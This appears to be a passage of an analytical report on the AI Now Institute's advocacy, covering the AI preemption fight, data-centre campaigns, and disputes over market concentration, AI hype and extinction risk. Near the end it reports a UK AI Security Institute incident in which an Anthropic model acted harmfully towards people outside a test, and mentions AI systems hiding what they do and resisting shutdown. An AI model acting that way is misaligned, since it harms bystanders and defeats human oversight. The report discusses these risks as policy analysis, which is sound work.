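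The House passed the bill the day after her testimony, with the ban still in it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. AI Now got the result it wanted, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of the ban's other opponents. Tech Oversight's *ROUNDUP* (2025) collected condemnations of the ban two days before Kak spoke. Legal Newsline's *State attorneys general oppose congressional ban on AI regulations* (2025) described a bipartisan group of attorneys general who stood to lose their power to enforce state law. The digital rights group EFF also objected, and the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025) named Alabama among the states whose enforcement the ban would block.

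Republican senators probably had more reason to listen to their own states' officials than to a critic of corporate power, but Kak did put the institute's version of the argument on the congressional record. Some of the institute's influence may also have come through former colleagues. Ben Winters, a former AI Now fellow who was by then at the Consumer Federation of America, and Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rebutted the case for the ban in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (Williams and Winters, 2025).

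### Campaigns since the Senate vote

Three weeks after the Senate vote, AI Now announced the People's AI Action Plan as a counterweight to the Trump administration's plan for AI. The White House published its own plan the next day and went ahead with faster permits for data centres, so AI Now's plan could not have affected it. AI Now's plan did give groups with different causes a common position.

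Data centres suit the strategy because they connect an abstract argument about industry power to a town's water, electricity bills and taxes. Brennan and colleagues report that six rate increases in less than two years raised household electricity bills in Georgia by 37%, and they attribute the increases to demand from data centres. At least 32 states offer tax subsidies to the industry. Brennan and colleagues would repeal or cap these subsidies, require operators to report their water and energy use every quarter, and put data centres in a separate class of electricity customer so that households do not pay for the centres' power lines. They would also stop new large projects until such protections exist.

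In December 2025 AI Now launched a policy toolkit for this campaign at an event it advertised as being about how to "stop data center expansion". In its June report, it had still allowed for slowing construction as well as stopping it. Local opponents had won some fights before the toolkit existed. Two counties in the Atlanta area had paused new projects, and a county board in Virginia had rejected a data centre campus with its own gas plant. Opponents had less success in state legislatures. Of several data centre bills in Virginia in early 2025, only one passed, and the governor vetoed it. AI Now drew on these fights for its strategy but cannot take credit for them.

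The healthcare work combines the nurses' case with research on gig work. An earlier report by Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda found that nursing apps made nurses bid against one another for shifts, which pushed wages down. Wells testified before a House subcommittee on workforce protections on 11 June 2026, and West appeared before the Senate Banking Committee five days later. *Artificial Power* also addresses banking. It warns that if many banks rely on one cloud provider, a single failure could hit them all, and it cites a warning from Gary Gensler, the former head of the US securities regulator, that reliance on a few AI models could help cause the next financial crisis.

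AI Now has worked on New York City's own use of AI. In 2024 it joined a coalition that testified to the City Council against MyCity, an online portal whose chatbot had told a resident that an employer could legally fire someone for filing a sexual harassment complaint. A year later, the city's technology chief still hoped to expand the chatbot. City hall has been friendlier to the institute since Zohran Mamdani, whose transition team included Kak, became mayor. AI Now has better access to him than it ever had to the people who wrote the preemption clause, but so far there is more evidence of that access than of any change in the city's policy.

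## Where critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

Critics of AI Now's diagnosis disagree with one another. Defenders of light regulation think competition already restrains the largest companies. Others think the institute has underrated how capable AI has become, and some of them fear that humans could lose control of it, which AI Now's staff regard as speculation.

### Is the market closed?

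In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, faulted him for discounting AI as a competitive threat and, in *District Court Ruling Against Google Casts Shadow Over Tech Industry* (2024), called the decision "a dangerous precedent based on faulty antitrust reasoning". NetChoice, a trade association, cited ChatGPT's rapid adoption as a sign of how suddenly technology markets change. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade association, criticized a Justice Department proposal to stop Google investing in rival AI companies, which it saw as regulation disguised as a court remedy. Both associations represent Google, but their claim that newcomers can threaten it can be tested.

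Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence for the critics. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the closed models that companies sell only as a service. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

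That gap is small but has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released this month, was 175. Open-weight developers have stayed close for more than two years without taking the lead, a pattern that Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, calls "perpetual catch-up".

Three months is probably a low estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, knowingly or not, so the longer lag may be closer to what a customer would notice. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept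 private.

A rival a few months behind can still push prices down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Mozilla's foundation has funded AI Now, so this evidence against a closed market comes from one of the institute's supporters. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that the Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at half the price. It cost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that closed-model companies are competing on price too.

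Kak and West answered this in 2023 by pointing out that an open model still needs computers to run on. For example, Ergo, the best American open-weight model, comes from Amazon, which rents out servers and can profit when customers use them to run Ergo or anyone else's free model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a fear that open models will turn AI models into a commodity. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic far more than the owners of the data centres.

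In 2026 Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari applied the same reasoning to Europe in a series that the AI Now Institute promoted. They argued that Europe's AI companies depend on the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that more European models, or more European customers for them, would not by themselves end that dependence.

The best official evidence on ties between AI developers and large cloud companies is the FTC staff's January 2025 report on AI partnerships. The agency required the companies to provide documents about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had received rights to equity or a share of revenue, along with some rights of consultation and control. The developers had also promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could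 make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. Lina Khan, who had brought AI Now's directors into the agency, ordered the study, but its account of the deals comes from the companies' own documents. The report described risks but did not find that the deals had broken the law.

Those developers have grown enormously since. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and wrote of an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". Neither company existed before 2015, so AI did let newcomers into the market, and Kak and West's image of start-ups as barnacles on Big Tech no longer fits these two well. Losing a customer of that size would hurt a supplier's revenue. Still, a duopoly is a poor example of an open market, and both companies grew with money and computing power from the largest firms.

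The other part of AI Now's case concerns distribution, on which a court has ruled. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, Mehta's remedy in September 2025 barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, but let it continue paying for placement and keep its Chrome browser. Constellation Research's *US v. Google ruling* (2025) notes that Google must also share search data with qualified competitors, and describes the decision as a bet that generative AI will erode Google's dominance. Coniglio had faulted Mehta for discounting AI, but in this decision Mehta gave it great weight, writing that generative AI had "changed the course of this case".

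Brennan, then AI Now's associate director, said Mehta's ruling "leaves the gates open for Google to carry over its search monopoly into AI". AI Now's *Decision in US vs Google Gets It Wrong on Generative AI* added that the court had failed to examine the wider AI market. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose steering council Kak chairs, drew a similar lesson from the trial: Google pays tens of billions of dollars a year for default placement, so the placement must be worth more than that to it, and the same channels can carry an AI assistant. But Mehta's ban on exclusive deals also covers Google's Gemini app, so he did more about AI than Brennan's statement suggests.

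Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) takes a position between the two. It reports the judge's finding that AI had made search more competitive, notes that Google still dominates, and concludes that antitrust cases alone are too slow.

The critics are right that the market for models is competitive. Several companies can build a leading model, and the price of using one a few months old falls quickly. But AI Now is largely right that power is concentrated in the cloud and in distribution, since far fewer companies own the clouds and fewer still can put an assistant on billions of phones. Mehta's remedy will help to test the argument about distribution. If Gemini does much better where Google pays for placement than where people choose an assistant themselves, that would support Brennan's warning. The current cloud contracts would show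 whether a developer as large as Anthropic can switch providers without a heavy penalty.

### Is AI mostly hype?

In a June 2025 report, Brennan and colleagues wrote of the AI industry, "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." Fourteen months later, Anthropic's annualized revenue, by SemiAnalysis's figure, exceeded the company's valuation at the time of the report.

The 2025 claim was that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. A company of any size can lose money if it spends enough on chips and on training its next model, but it would be surprising if none of the uses behind $65 billion in sales covered its own running costs. Later evidence has weakened the second part of the claim most.

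Brennan and colleagues also described AI as something companies force into every app, and denied that it was "a technology being embraced by a society glad of its utility". OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Some use its products because their employer insists, and many pay nothing, so the number is weak evidence of how much they value the service. But it is hard to explain use on that scale by pressure alone.

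The change in capability is larger. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often an AI agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent that succeeds on two in five projects cannot replace a freelancer outright, but it can take a good deal of the work. The research that Brennan and colleagues cited, in which AI systems failed at even basic tasks in real settings, no longer describes the leading models.

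The claim may still be true of particular products. A tenant-screening program or a city chatbot does not improve just because a better model exists elsewhere. AI Now's evidence about such systems has to be judged case by case.

It is also too early to tell whether the institute's forecast of a crash is right. A technology can be useful and still ruin many of its investors, as railways did. In November 2025 AI Now promoted a Wall Street Journal article arguing that Washington was already bailing out the industry. Rising revenue makes a collapse less likely, but how much less depends on costs. Accounts showing what OpenAI and Anthropic earn after paying for computing, including for training, would settle most of this question.

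Heidy Khlaaf's criticism of the industry's claims has been narrower and has held up better. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, she told NBC News that the company's account lacked details others would need to verify it. She also told The Guardian that the limited release kept independent experts from evaluating the claims. That objection is fair whether or not the claims are true. She later called an announcement about Mythos "a marketing post", which is a judgement about motive and much harder to test.

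AI Now's argument about power can still hold after most of these corrections. Brennan and colleagues wrote that their warning held "whether or not the technology even works well". Better AI may even strengthen the argument, because an employer who can hand two-fifths of a job to software has more leverage over the person doing it, and a government that relies on a few companies' models is less free to discipline those companies.

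The institute's advice is harder to defend if AI is useful. Stopping new data centres would then delay things that people want, and AI Now has to show that a halt would prevent more harm than the delay would cause. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes the technology seriously without accepting the industry's grandest predictions. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society and remained tools under human control. Narayanan has a connection to AI Now, which thanked him among others for contributing to its 2025 report.

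### Does fear of losing control distract from present harms?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes what followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as people intend (alignment science), put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

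Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get rich. AI Now's staff have made similar arguments. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of a WIRED article from 10 November 2026, Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. She pointed to risk assessment, an existing field with its own rigorous standards and methods.

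In the industries where Khlaaf has worked, engineers first establish what a system is for and where it will run. They then list the ways it could hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious each one is, and decide what evidence would show that the danger is acceptably low. Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI don't rest on this kind of analysis. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of them as a "gut feeling", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

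Researchers who take the risk seriously reply that a danger can be real before anyone can measure it. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, argues that every other effort to make society resilient is wasted if humanity dies out. That argument works only if the probability of extinction is more than negligible, which is the point in dispute.

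In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the charge of distraction with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He adds that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after leaving. Coxon, whose posts appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), also insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt".

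This is good evidence that the people giving the warnings believe them. It is a weaker answer to AI Now's 2025 report, which objected to the effect of such warnings, because sincere people can also draw attention away from other problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for that effect in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The effect could still exist in politics, because legislators have limited time to divide between problems. Counting hearings, laws and grants before and after September 2026 would be a better test of the effect in politics.

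Experts disagree less than they appear to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The survey Alexander cites was not limited to imminent danger, so a researcher could agree with both its result and the view the Inquirer reported. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

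Even so, some early signs of trouble have appeared. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a test during which an Anthropic model acted harmfully towards people outside the test. That month, Boyan Milanov of AI Now told The New York Times, in an article on AI's rogue behaviour, that companies are responsible when they fail to follow standard cybersecurity practice. He is right that ordinary precautions can contain a badly behaved system, but they do not explain why it behaves badly, which is what alignment researchers want to know. Containment also gets harder as systems get better at finding weaknesses.

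Timnit Gebru, who contributed to AI Now's 2025 report, and Émile Torres argue, according to Globaia's summary, that engineers cannot safety-test a system meant to do any task under any circumstances. If so, the traditional safety engineering methods Khlaaf uses cannot certify a general-purpose model for general use, and a strict regulator would keep it off the market. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction would welcome that result, so the dispute over which danger is real matters less to policy than it seems to, at least in decisions about whether to release a model.

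### Shared distrust of company promises

Neither camp thinks AI companies should police themselves. When negotiators proposed a voluntary AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit, Alli Finn of AI Now said the signatories could not be trusted to "grade their own homework". Coxon has made much the same complaint about his two former employers. West told Al Jazeera in September 2026 that an unregulated sector was in a "race to the bottom", and Amodei warned in 2017 that competition could make laboratories less careful about safety.

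They also share some of the worry about power. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that whoever controlled a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and that this concern was separate from the existential one. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* joins the two arguments by asking why private companies should have such power over the future, whether or not AI leads to extinction.

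There is less agreement about remedies. A licence that only a few well-guarded laboratories could obtain might slow a dangerous race, but it would also protect those laboratories from competitors. Open-weight models involve a similar trade-off between safety and competition. They are the main source of competition in the market for models, but nobody can recall the weights once a developer has released them.
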